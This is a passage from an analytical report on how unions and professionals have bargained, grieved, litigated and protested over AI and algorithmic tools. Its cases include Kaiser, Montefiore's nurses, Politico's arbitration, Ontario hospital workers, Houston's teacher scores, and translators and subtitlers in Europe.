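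The California Nurses Association does not belong to the Alliance, so the complaints do not show that the 2025 agreement failed. But they suggest its notice clause would do little for these nurses, who already know that Kaiser times their calls. A right to contest a score would help them more, as would a rule like the one that barred UPS from disciplining drivers based on tracking data alone.

A 15-minute limit on calls gives nurses a reason to hurry patients who are confused or frightened, but it also shortens the wait for the next patient. To find out whether the limit is too short, Kaiser could relax it for a random group of nurses and compare how often their patients and other nurses' patients later need emergency care.

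### Employers' case for speed

Kaiser's managers talked about speed more than any other interest. They argued that slow decisions can delay better care, frustrate clinicians and put Kaiser at a disadvantage against competitors. Rapid progress in AI strengthens this argument, because a contract often lasts three years or more, and a clause aimed at the faults of an old tool can keep out a new one that doesn't have them.

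Consultation harms patients when it delays a good tool. Suppose a tool would prevent five serious errors a month, and consulting staff delays it by four months. Patients then suffer 20 errors that the tool would have prevented. But suppose staff sometimes find a hidden fault that would have caused 30 errors. Consultation then prevents more errors than it allows only if staff find such a fault more than two times in three. If consultation takes one month, the delay allows five errors, and staff need to find a fault only more than one time in six. An employer worried about speed therefore has a good reason to limit how long consultation takes, but a much weaker reason to avoid it.

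Union members of the subgroup replied that involving workers early saves time, because workers spot problems before they become expensive for Kaiser to fix. They described tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before workers could comment. The subgroup had read the article about Duke's tools, and the failure of Duke's heart attack tool fits the union members' argument. But people are more likely to remember a failure like this than a consultation that found no problems. Since Kaiser's regions make many of their own purchases, Kaiser could compare how long tools took to come into regular use with and without staff help in choosing them.

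The manager who feared endless grievances over "inception" had a reasonable concern, but a contract could address it with a more precise term. For example, it could require consultation before Kaiser signs a purchase contract or starts a pilot, since both events have dates.

### Contracts won with a strike or the threat of one

Some unions have obtained AI clauses through more traditional bargaining. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, where the union represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners, voted 99% in favour of authorizing a strike on 15 October 2026 and ratified a new contract 11 days later. Staffing was a major issue in the talks, so the strike vote was not mainly about AI. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI,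 meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian also won their first AI safeguards that year, in a tentative deal to end a long strike, according to Fortune (2026).

Allegheny's aim of protecting staffing ratios is easier to enforce than its aim of protecting clinical judgment. A staffing ratio is a number of patients per nurse, so if the hospital used software to justify giving each nurse more patients, the union could prove the increase from the schedule. But the record looks the same whether a nurse agrees with a score or follows it against her better judgment.

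The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract that followed let film and television writers refuse to use AI, and required studios to disclose whether any material they gave writers came from AI. Writers who wanted to use AI needed the studio's consent.

The contract also protected writers' pay. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio could otherwise have generated a rough draft with a chatbot and hired a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. Under the 2023 terms, AI output did not count as literary material or source material, so the draft could not reduce the writer's pay or credit. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, though the guild reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

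The writers won specific prohibitions after going on strike, whereas Kaiser's subgroup finished its work before the strikes and produced mostly committees and training. Kochan and colleagues argue that traditional bargaining could not have produced the Kaiser agreement, and they may be right, since a strike can't make managers consider ideas openly. They also acknowledge that the agreement gives less attention to protecting employees than some others. Two contracts are too few to establish a pattern, but the survey's link between strike preparation and technology clauses is consistent with one. A union may do well to cooperate if it wants to help choose tools, but it will probably need a credible strike threat if it wants its members to be able to refuse them.

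### From wording to practice

A union can enforce a clause only if someone notices a violation, and many members don't know what their contract contains, so some violations probably go unreported. In the survey, members who said their contract had a clause on automated management were more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work. The clauses may have given them that input, but workers who already had input may also have been better at winning clauses or remembering them.

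At Kaiser, several union representatives said that existing agreements already required workers' involvement in technology decisions. But they described tools introduced without it, and some complained that the partnership's principles did not always reach the people who run daily operations. The new text could also go unheeded. It gave the parties 120 days after ratification to set up the task force, or until early August for contracts ratified in early April. In July, Kochan and colleagues still listed its launch as a next step. Once the task force meets, its minutes and Kaiser's purchase orders would show whether members hear about tools before Kaiser buys them. At Michigan, useful evidence would be a case in which a librarian declined to use AI, including how her manager responded.

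## Grievances, arbitrations and lawsuits over algorithmic tools

An AI clause is first tested when a union accuses an employer of breaking it and an outsider has to decide who is right. Few disputes have gone that far. One at the news organization Politico has ended, while one at a Bronx hospital, over protections that nurses won by striking, is still open. Among professionals without a suitable clause, hospital staff in Ontario asked an arbitration board to write one, and teachers in Houston sued in federal court.

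### The Montefiore layoffs

Thousands of nurses at New York City hospitals went on strike on 12 January 2026. Four weeks later, Southwick's *Over 10,000 New York City nurses approve contract* (2026) reported a deal for those at Montefiore, in the Bronx, and at Mount Sinai, with raises of 12% over three years. Only the nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian stayed out for the 41 days that news reports usually give as the strike's length. They rejected an earlier offer and ended their strike on 21 February, according to AJMC (2026). A New York State Nurses Association release, *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), dates the other nurses' return to 14 February at the latest, so Montefiore's were out for about a month.

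Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Labor Notes report, quotes from the two AI provisions in the nurses' new contract. If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital is supposed to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts". The hospital also may not require nurses to use AI that would "conflict with or override" their reasonable clinical decisions.

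Twelve of the nurses worked in utilization review. They went through patients' records and showed insurers that the care was medically necessary, so the insurers would pay for it. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. She recalls in TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) that they came back from the strike to find their workflows changed without explanation. On 28 May the hospital sent all 12 a layoff letter, and their jobs ended on 12 July. The hospital had signed a contract with Datavant, a health data company, to do the work.

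Montefiore's descriptions of the arrangement are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson called Datavant's product a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". According to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, one nurse said management had said Datavant was not AI. She had also heard that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, but not whether a nurse or a machine would do this. The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* reports that the hospital denies having replaced workers with Datavant. Jacobin reports that executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI language may not apply, but this also means they can't rule out that it is AI. Some of these statements have reached the public only through the nurses and their supporters,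 and Montefiore may put its case more carefully to an arbitrator.

### What the Montefiore clause requires

The staffing provision applies only if the technology is AI and caused the cut. If so, the hospital must meet with the union. Nothing in the published wording prevents the hospital from laying off the nurses after that meeting, so this clause belongs with consultation, near the weak end of the earlier ranking.

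The hospital's "nonclinical" argument does not help it much, because a drop in staffing triggers the duty to meet whether or not the software is clinical. The argument that Datavant's product may not be AI is a much greater threat to the nurses' case, and so is causation. Montefiore could argue that it cut the jobs because it outsourced the work, and that the contractor's choice of technology is the contractor's business. The clause covering nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian may be even harder to use. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposed the settlement, quotes what appears to be that clause, which requires the technology to have "directly" caused the reduction. The site objects, correctly given the wording, that the clause promises discussions but protects no jobs.

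The provision on clinical decisions prohibits the hospital from making nurses use certain AI. But once the 12 were gone, there may have been no union members doing the reviews for it to protect. The description of the work as "nonclinical" matters more for this provision, since software that only handles paperwork doesn't override clinical decisions. Shuler disputes that description of her job, telling The Guardian that it often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge plans.

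The nurses have filed two grievances. In the first, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), they complain that the hospital sent out layoff notices without first meeting the union. The published wording sets no deadline for the meeting, but an arbitrator could well decide that it had to come before the layoffs, since its purpose was to avoid them. The nurses filed the second grievance months later, when they began to suspect that managers were doing some of the reviews Datavant was supposed to cover. Contracts often reserve certain work for union members, and the union can try to prove a violation of such a rule without knowing anything about Datavant's software.

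The two grievances partly conflict, because the more of the old work managers do by hand, the less of the cut the union can blame on AI. Both could still be right if the software handles routine cases and managers take the difficult ones, which would also suggest that the software can't do the whole job.

By 8 December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling on either grievance. If the union wins the first one, the arbitrator could order the hospital to hold the meeting, and might order it to restore the jobs until then. After the meeting, the hospital could probably go ahead with the cuts. The nurses have so far gained more from an older part of their contract, which lets displaced staff use their seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, although some have chosen to retire.

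The union has also publicized Datavant's links to Palantir and a settlement over a data breach. This may help the union with politicians, but it is irrelevant to whether the hospital broke this clause. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) argues that patients need experienced nurses to get their care covered. The hospital must already have the figures to check this. If the union is right, insurers' refusals of Montefiore's claims should have risen since July relative to similar hospitals that kept their reviewers, with the largest increase in complicated cases. If refusals stayed level, the nurses would still have lost their jobs, but the argument about patients would be much weaker.

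### Politico's two AI products

Politico's journalists won their case with a clause that is not obviously stronger. Their first contract took 20 months to negotiate, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*, and runs from February 2024 to the end of January 2027. Their local union, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), has published the full text.

Under the AI article in Politico's union contract, the company "may adopt new AI technology", but it must give 60 days' notice of any that will "materially and substantively" affect the journalists' duties, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. If the two sides haven't agreed after 60 days, the company may implement its final proposal. The contract's job protections include a ban on AI layoffs in its first 15 months and ten extra weeks of severance pay for anyone who loses a job to AI later.

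Only one sentence in the contract limits what the AI itself may do. It says that when Politico or its staff use AI to assist in newsgathering, they must follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics and the work must "involve human oversight". Another article bars strikes and any concerted refusal to work during the contract's term, so the journalists could not lawfully have boycotted the tools together. They had to file a grievance and wait.

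They objected to two products:

- **Live Summaries** generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate, which Politico put at the top of its homepage without editing. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) describes one summary that used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style rules forbid. The union said the company removed errors quietly instead of publishing corrections.
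- **Report-Builder**, made with the company Capitol AI, went live in March 2025 and wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers to Politico's professional service. According to the union, it treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still in force, and invented causes for lobbying groups that did not exist.

At the hearing in July 2025, Politico argued that such experiments did not have to meet the newsroom's standards. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays Nieman Lab's account of the testimony. Joe Schatz, a deputy editor-in-chief, admitted that he would not publish some of Report-Builder's output as articles. But he said the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review what it wrote. This defence was risky because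 the clause required human oversight, and Schatz's account amounted to saying that no journalist had provided it.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had launched both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This account comes from the winning side, but management did not dispute it in public. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief said in a statement that they respected the decision and would follow through on it (printed in full in Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025). They also told staff that the company had to adapt quickly and did not plan on being left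 behind.

The ruling left the remedy open. After months of talks, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The notice provision alone could not have required this much. If Politico had given the union 60 days' notice of Report-Builder and bargained in good faith, it could have launched the tool over the union's objections, provided that someone checked the reports.

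The requirement that a person check every 500-word report before a subscriber saw it was probably decisive, because it removed much of the point of generating reports on demand. Politico may also have found the product too embarrassing to defend by then, and nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers used it. Its internal messages from the winter of 2025–26 would show whether managers were already thinking of dropping it.

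The ruling returned little work to journalists. They had covered conventions and debates before, but nobody had been writing custom reports for individual subscribers, and subscribers who liked that service lost it. The benefit to readers is clearer, because they no longer risk paying for a report that misstates abortion law. The ruling is weak evidence about what AI can do now, because both products ran on models from 2024 or early 2025 and today's are far more capable. Politico can propose a new tool at any time, with 60 days' notice and an editor to check the output.

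The right to arbitrate a grievance lasts only for this contract's term. Unless the two sides extend the contract or sign a new one, the journalists could lose that right after 31 January 2027, even if the AI article stays in force during talks on the next contract.

### The Ontario hospitals

The Ontario board was setting the terms of a new contract rather than deciding, like Politico's arbitrator, whether anyone had broken an existing one. Hospital workers in the province may not strike, so when they and their employers can't agree on a contract, an arbitration board writes the disputed terms. This is called interest arbitration.

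The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) represents 14,000 employees in various health occupations at 57 hospitals. It asked the board, chaired by Colin Johnston, for about 20 changes besides pay, including a requirement that hospitals give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board rejected the notice requirement on 17 August 2026. The board saw no need to change the contract's existing article on technological change, which it considered broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

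Canadian HR Reporter presents the award as a sign of employers' resistance. The hospitals evidently did not agree to the clause, or the board would not have had to consider it. But it is striking that the union could not get even notice, the weakest kind of AI clause. Interest arbitrators tend to be cautious. They usually try to reproduce the deal the two sides would have reached on their own, and they want evidence of a need before adding something new. A union will often struggle to show that need when the tools have not yet caused trouble.

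The refusal may still help the union. If a hospital brings in AI without following the article on technological change, OPSEU can cite the board's view that the article covers AI. The union would have to prove only that the product is a technological change, not that it counts as AI. Montefiore's nurses might be better off with such a clause, because a hospital can hardly claim not to know whether it has changed its technology.

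Whether the old article is a good substitute depends on what triggers it. Clauses of this type often apply only when a change displaces staff or significantly alters their jobs. If this one does, a hospital could start scoring X-rays by urgency without telling the technicians, as long as nobody's position changed. OPSEU's proposal would have required notice. The contract expires on 31 March 2027, so the union can soon ask again, preferably with examples of tools introduced without notice.

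The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which represents nearly 310,000 workers in Ontario, argues in its 2025 bargaining guide that no single AI clause can protect workers and that local unions should review their whole agreement. Its recommendations include using limits on contracting out to stop employers from handing union members' work to AI. Such a limit would have addressed what happened at Montefiore without any argument about Datavant's software.

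### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test results. Some teachers get classes that are already ahead, so comparing raw results would be unfair. The model therefore uses pupils' earlier scores to predict their progress. If they do better or worse than predicted, on average, it attributes the difference to the teacher.

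Houston's model, EVAAS, came from the software company SAS. It compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance. The resulting score put the teacher in one of five categories, with scores above 2 in the highest and scores below −2 in the lowest.

Suppose a teacher's 25 pupils score 3.6 points lower than expected on average, with a standard error of 1.5. The quotient is −3.6 ÷ 1.5 = −2.4, which puts her in the lowest category. A colleague with ten pupils and the same shortfall would have a larger standard error, about 2.4, and a quotient of −1.5, which would put her one category higher. In practice, neither teacher could check her result, because the expected progress came from a far more complicated calculation involving many other pupils and teachers, and SAS kept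 the program secret.

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the district in 2014. Their most successful argument relied on procedural due process, the constitutional rule that government must use a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property. A Texas teacher's contract counts as property for this purpose while it lasts. A fair procedure includes a chance to show that the case against you is mistaken, and the teachers said they had no such chance when the case against them rested on a number they couldn't verify.

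In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The district had conceded that teachers had no access to the algorithms and data they needed to check their evaluation scores. The teachers' expert saw some material from SAS, the company that calculated the scores, under a court order, but could not reproduce them either. The district also admitted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct them because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's score. Judge Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. In his view, the company could keep its trade secrets, and the remedy would be for the district to stop basing employment decisions on secret algorithms.

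The teachers' other claims failed. They argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way of judging them, but the Constitution allows government to use an imprecise measure if it has some rational connection to a legitimate goal, such as better teaching. The court also rejected arguments that the system was unconstitutionally vague and denied teachers equal protection. Any protection the court might have given teachers therefore depended on whether they could check their scores, not on how accurate the scores were.

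The two sides settled in October 2017, before a trial. The district promised not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable, set up a panel to discuss how it evaluated teachers, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The promise mainly covered dismissal, and the district could still use a formula that teachers could inspect.

The district had already stopped using EVAAS by then. In 2016 the school board split evenly on renewing SAS's contract, so the contract ended. The pending lawsuit may have influenced some of those votes, but cost and doubts about the scores were also reasons to vote no, so the lawsuit deserves more credit for the promise than for the end of the software. Texas took over the district in 2023, and the new superintendent, Mike Miles, designed an evaluation system that again counted pupils' test results.

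It isn't clear that pupils were better off without the scores. The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found in 2014 that pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. They used a different model and another city's data, and a measure can be informative on average but too noisy to justify dismissing a particular person. But their results are a reason to want scores that teachers can check, which is roughly what the Houston settlement still permits.

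### What each side had to prove

| Case | What the union had to show | How long it took | Did the tool stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montefiore | AI caused the job cuts, and the hospital held no meeting first | No reported ruling six months after the layoff letter | No |
| Politico | The company gave no notice and provided no human oversight | 15 months from the first grievances to a ruling, 21 to a remedy | Yes, both products |
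| Ontario | The contract needed a new clause | About five months from the hearings to the award | The case was not about a particular tool |
| Houston | Teachers could not check their scores | Three years to a ruling, three and a half to a settlement | Yes, but before the ruling |

Politico's journalists had the easiest facts to prove, because their union knew whether it had received a notice and anyone could see the errors on the website. At Montefiore, the crucial facts are inside a contractor's software. US employers generally have to give a union the information it needs to pursue a grievance, but that duty is less useful if the employer says it does not have the information.

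In Houston, by contrast, the formula's secrecy was the teachers' best argument. They did not need to know how the formula worked, because being unable to find out was itself the violation. Nurses at a private hospital can't use this argument, since constitutional due process restricts only the government. Their union could seek the same effect through a contract clause that treats a contractor's product as AI unless the employer shows otherwise. Such a clause would place little burden on an honest employer.

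Politico's claim that its tool was outside the newsroom also resembles Montefiore's claim that the technology is a matter for Datavant. The arbitrator rejected Politico's claim, but Politico was publishing the reports under its own name, and a hospital that has outsourced a whole task is further removed from the software. NewsGuild calls the Politico ruling an important precedent, but later labour arbitrators are not bound by it, though they may find it convincing.

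The delays affected the two groups differently. Politico's journalists kept working while Report-Builder ran for about 14 months, and the main harm was to readers and to the journalists' reputation. The Montefiore nurses had to find another post or retire within 45 days, and a ruling in 2027 can't restore the working time a retired nurse has lost. A union that expects layoffs therefore needs a clause that keeps jobs in place until the dispute is over, even if this occasionally delays a good tool.

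Most professionals could not have brought any of these cases. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the US workforce has no union representation. NewsGuild, which has been unusually active, counts only 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. People affected by a tool can sometimes sue when the professionals who use it can't, as in the test case that ended Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme.

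## Surveys and market records on translators

Most translators work freelance, so they have no employer to file a grievance against, and a publisher or agency can offer a job they refuse to someone else. *Zur Einkommenssituation der Literaturübersetzenden in Deutschland* (2026), a paper from the German literary translators' association VdÜ, reports that many publishers, especially the big groups, offer only non-negotiable standard contracts. Acting together is also risky, because competition law treats self-employed people as businesses, and a joint demand for minimum rates can count as price-fixing.

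Translators also lack most of the other things that make a refusal effective. In most countries anyone may sell translations without a licence, and a translator who works into Spanish or English competes with people all over the world. Many clients can't read the language of the translation they buy, so they don't notice the mistakes in a fluent machine translation. Others notice them and decide the text is good enough.

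Publishers of cheap fiction have the most to gain from that decision. At €19.27 a page, the German average for 2021 to 2023 according to VdÜ's *Honorarumfrage Buch 2023/24*, translating a 180-page romance costs about €3,470. If the book sells 3,000 copies at €4.99, the translation costs €1.16 a copy, nearly a quarter of the price. If it sells 50,000, the translation costs seven cents a copy, and replacing the translator would hardly save enough to justify a bad review.

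### Post-editing and what it pays

Post-editing means correcting machine-translated text instead of translating from scratch. Commercial translators have done it for years, and some book publishers are now trying it. The German freelance editors' association VFLL warns its members in *Achtung, Übersetzungslektor\*innen* (2025) that publishers are offering this work at editing rates. Translating a page usually pays about four times as much as editing it, and the association argues that correcting a machine draft is closer to translating.

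Whether a translator loses money depends on how long the corrections take. Fock and Schickenberg (2012), in *Literaturübersetzende in Deutschland*, found that German literary translators averaged about 1,100 pages a year. At 1,650 working hours a year, that is an hour and a half per page, or €12.85 an hour at the average fee. Only about half of them worked full-time, so many are probably faster, but a faster pace would raise all the figures below in proportion.

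| Time to correct a page | Hourly pay at a quarter of the translation fee (€4.82 a page) | Hourly pay at half the fee (€9.64 a page) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes, as long as translating it | €3.21 | €6.43 |
| 45 minutes | €6.43 | €12.85 |
| 22.5 minutes | €12.85 | €25.71 |

At the editing rate, she has to work four times as fast to earn what she did before. She may also lose royalties. Germany's highest civil court has set minimum royalties for translators, which apply once a book has sold 5,000 copies, but 38% of contracts in the VdÜ survey fell below these minimums.

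Literary translators mostly say that post-editing saves them little or no time. In a survey by the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL, 2024), most respondents who had done post-editing said it took at least as much work as translating. Participants in a project described in Pro Helvetia's *Artificial intelligence in literary translation* got a rough draft sooner, but then spent so long deciding what to change that they could hardly claim to have saved time. The translators have an interest in the answer, and the CEATL survey dates from October 2023. Today's models produce much better drafts, so the time saved has probably grown.

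A publisher could settle the matter by paying the translator by the hour for the first few chapters. This would cost the publisher little if the drafts are as good as it thinks, and if they are bad, the translator would not bear the loss.

Translators also cannot refuse post-editing unless they know that the text is machine-translated. About 10% of CEATL's respondents had been asked to post-edit, and a third of those said the client had never or only occasionally told them that the text came from a machine.

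### What the surveys can show

Most surveys of translators come from their own associations. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports a survey by the UK's Society of Authors, and *Translators' work-related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) covers members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), also in the UK. CEATL's *AI Survey for individual literary translators* (2024) gives the sample for the European survey.

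| Survey | Date | Translators who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEATL | October 2023 | 1,497 association members and 235 others | 74% had a negative view of using AI |
| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 78 | 36% had lost work to generative AI |
| ITI | 2024 | 381 | Work satisfaction was moderately high |

The Society of Authors' figure became well known, and Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* describes how the Society used it to launch a campaign for human translators in June 2025. But 36% of 78 is only about 28 people. Even a random sample of 78 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and these respondents chose whether to answer. The Society has 12,500 members and got 787 replies in total, and translators who had lost work may well have been keener to reply than those who hadn't.

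The ITI survey has the opposite problem, because it may miss the people AI hurt most. A translator who has already given up has little reason to keep paying for membership. Respondents scored higher than British academics on most aspects of working life, though some of their scores, including the one for control over their work, were not high. Most also intended to stay in the profession. According to ITI's full report, however, some members wrote that they were seriously considering leaving because AI had left them with too little work.

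Neither survey can establish that AI caused the losses. A freelancer usually knows only that a client has stopped sending work. The client may have switched to software, found someone cheaper or published fewer books, and a translator who has been reading about AI is likely to suspect the software. Surveying more volunteers would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show why the clients left.

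Income records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, but the cause of translators' low earnings is still uncertain. In German social insurance records, literary translators' average income for 2024 was €20,363 before deductions, less than a third of the national average. Between 2020 and 2023, the average page fee rose by 2.9% while prices rose by almost 17%, so the average fee fell by about 12% in real terms. Publishers signed many of those contracts before ChatGPT existed.

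Comparing places or clients that adopted machine translation at different rates gives better evidence of its effects. The economist Carl Frey compared US regions that differed in their use of Google Translate. He estimates that about 28,000 more translation jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation, according to Manning (2026) in *Translation in the Age of AI*. The figure covers lost job growth, mostly from before the current models, and doesn't show how many existing translators lost work.

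A 2025 Microsoft study, cited in Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*, found that 98% of translators' work overlaps with what people ask Microsoft's Copilot to do. The figure is based on what people request, and some of those requests may come from people, such as tourists, who would never have hired a translator.

The surveys also give little information about refusal. Half of CEATL's respondents had chosen to use AI on a literary project, mostly a few times and for single phrases, so some translators with a negative view of AI had still used it. In the Society of Authors' survey, 8% of translators, or about six people, had used generative AI because a publisher or other client asked them to. To measure what refusing achieves, researchers would have to ask translators whether they had turned down a post-editing job and whether the client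 then offered them a translation job, offered more money or never came back.

### The Harlequin protest

In November 2025, Harlequin France told translators of its Azur series of short romances that it would switch to machine translation, according to *Harlequin France Shifts to AI Translation* (Hershberger, 2026). The French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and a collective called En chair et en os ("In the Flesh") protested publicly on 15 December. They said that several dozen regular translators had been told by phone that their current contracts would be their last. A communications agency, Fluent Planet, would run the books through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the results.

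Some of these translators had worked for Harlequin for up to 20 years. Because French law treats them as authors, the publisher did not have to give them notice, and they could not claim unemployment benefit. They could apply to Fluent Planet for post-editing work, with no guarantee of getting any. ATLF said many were refusing.

Harlequin's owner, HarperCollins France, gave a milder account in Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026). It said it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, which employed experienced translators who used AI for part of their work, and that it had not published any series translated "solely" by machine. It also said that sales were falling and that it wanted to keep publishing as many books as possible at the same low price, which is €4.99 for Azur.

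The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The publisher denied that the books would appear without human corrections, but ATLF had never claimed they would. The publisher did not deny ending the translators' work, and that loss could be permanent for them even if the company calls the change a test.

The publisher responded to the protest with a public explanation but offered no concession in it. According to Publishers Weekly's later summary of a report by the writers' organization PEN America, the division stopped using many of its translators in January 2026. Their refusal to post-edit could have hurt Harlequin only if Fluent Planet had been unable to find replacements. Unlike the nurses in the invented triage dispute, who could at least keep their score out of patients' charts, these translators no longer had any part in producing the books.

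Readers might gain from the switch if it saves a series that would otherwise close, but they lose if the prose gets worse and they have no cheap alternative. Harlequin could test the prose by giving readers unlabeled chapters from both processes and asking which they prefer. ATLF says the publisher is switching one series at a time, which would also help researchers measure the effect on translators by comparing the incomes of those whose series switched first with the incomes of those whose series switched later.

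The case for refusing is weaker where nobody would have paid for a human translation. Two start-ups, GlobeScribe and Ailaysa, are pursuing older titles, as well as languages with relatively little text to train software on. If a publisher would never have commissioned a Tamil edition of a forgotten novel, stopping a machine translation doesn't save a translator's job, and it leaves Tamil readers without the book.

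The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced plans to translate commercial fiction with AI. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) reports that, in response to criticism from translators and authors, the publisher said it would do so only with the author's permission. The criticism may not have prompted this condition, since a spokesperson had already mentioned asking authors in an earlier newspaper article. The condition gives the veto to authors, who may care more about reaching Dutch readers than about who translates the book.

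### Subtitlers against post-editing

Subtitlers work at the end of a longer chain of contracts. A streaming platform hires a subtitling company, which may hire another, which hires the freelancer. When the Korean series *Squid Game* became a worldwide hit in 2021, ATRAE, the Spanish association of audiovisual translators, was shocked to learn that the show's subtitles were post-edited machine translation. It urged the major platforms to end the practice.

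MultiLingual's *ATRAE president elaborates on open letter to Iyuno-SDI* describes a May 2022 white paper in which Iyuno-SDI, a large subtitling company, attributed falling quality to a shortage of workers and said that higher pay would not fix this in the short term. ATRAE replied with an open letter. A shortage would normally strengthen subtitlers' bargaining position, but it also gives companies a reason to buy software that needs fewer of them.

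In *Machine-translated subtitling* (2022), ATAA, a French association of 550 audiovisual translators, called on colleagues to turn down post-editing jobs "systematically". ATAA originally named a streaming platform that was about to launch in France, saying the platform's subcontractors relied heavily on machine translation. After the platform's representatives told ATAA that they opposed machine-translated subtitles, ATAA removed the company's name from the statement but added that the jobs offered to subtitlers had not changed.

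The platform may have been sincere, but its opinion made no difference to a freelancer whose work came from a subcontractor unless the platform also banned machine drafts in the subcontractor's contract and checked compliance. AVTE (2024), the European federation of these associations, was still complaining in April 2024 that the industry increasingly saw post-editing as an adequate substitute for translation. Post-editing might have spread faster without the protests, but nobody has published a record of job offers before and after the boycott to show it.

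German voice actors may have more power than subtitlers over the same kind of client, because viewers notice when a familiar character sounds different, while few would notice a new subtitler. The Independent's *Voice actors boycott Netflix over AI concerns* reports that the actors began a boycott over a contract clause that lets Netflix train AI on their recordings.

### A right to refuse in Finland

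Finnish subtitlers have won a written right to refuse some work, after a long dispute mostly about pay. *Freelance journalists and translators take action against translation firm BTI* (Atarah, 2012) reports that more than 100 of them resigned from the translation company BTI in October 2012, and that their unions called a boycott. In March 2015, the Union of Journalists in Finland (2015) announced a breakthrough on a collective agreement for translation agencies. But in *AV translators* (2016), the union complained that BTI had dismissed some of the translators covered by the agreement immediately after signing it, and was paying freelancers a fraction of the agreed rates.

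The Union of Journalists in Finland's *Collective Agreement for AV Translation Companies* (2024) covers 1 May 2023 to 30 April 2025. It bars companies from requiring translators to act against their professional ethics, or to use or modify another translator's work without that person's permission. Anyone who refuses on these grounds "must not be pressured or subjected to other consequences". After April 2025, the agreement renews for a year at a time unless one side ends it.

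This clause lets a subtitler refuse on the spot, whereas American employees with a grievance procedure must usually "work now, grieve later". But it does not mention machine translation, and a machine draft is probably not the work of "another translator", so a subtitler would have to argue that correcting it breaches professional ethics. The same agreement requires companies to train employees in any software the employees must use, which implies that companies may require some. A self-employed subtitler would also find it hard to prove that a company had stopped sending her work because she refused.

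Most Finnish subtitlers are self-employed, and the agreement's minimum rates for them may matter more than the ethics clause. The unions had sought such rates in 2019 and threatened what would have been the first strike by self-employed workers in Finland (Union of Journalists in Finland, *Strike notice served in AV translators' dispute*, 2019). A settlement averted the strike. According to the union's *Historic AV translation collective agreement* (2023), the national conciliator could not resolve the issue of rates without a change in the law. In September 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let some self-employed people in a weak position bargain collectively, and a few months later the companies agreed to minimum rates.

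The timing suggests competition law had been the main obstacle, though the guidelines would have achieved little without unions ready to use them. Language probably helped too, because few people outside Finland can write good Finnish subtitles, so these translators face less foreign competition than those who translate into English.

Only four companies signed the Finnish agreement in 2023. BTI Studios and SDI Media had signed an earlier version with the Union of Journalists in Finland, but they later became part of Iyuno-SDI, the company in the Spanish dispute, which did not sign in 2023. A client in Helsinki that dislikes the Finnish terms may be able to go to a company that never accepted them, whereas the Hollywood writers' right to refuse AI binds the big studios.

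### Where the law requires a person

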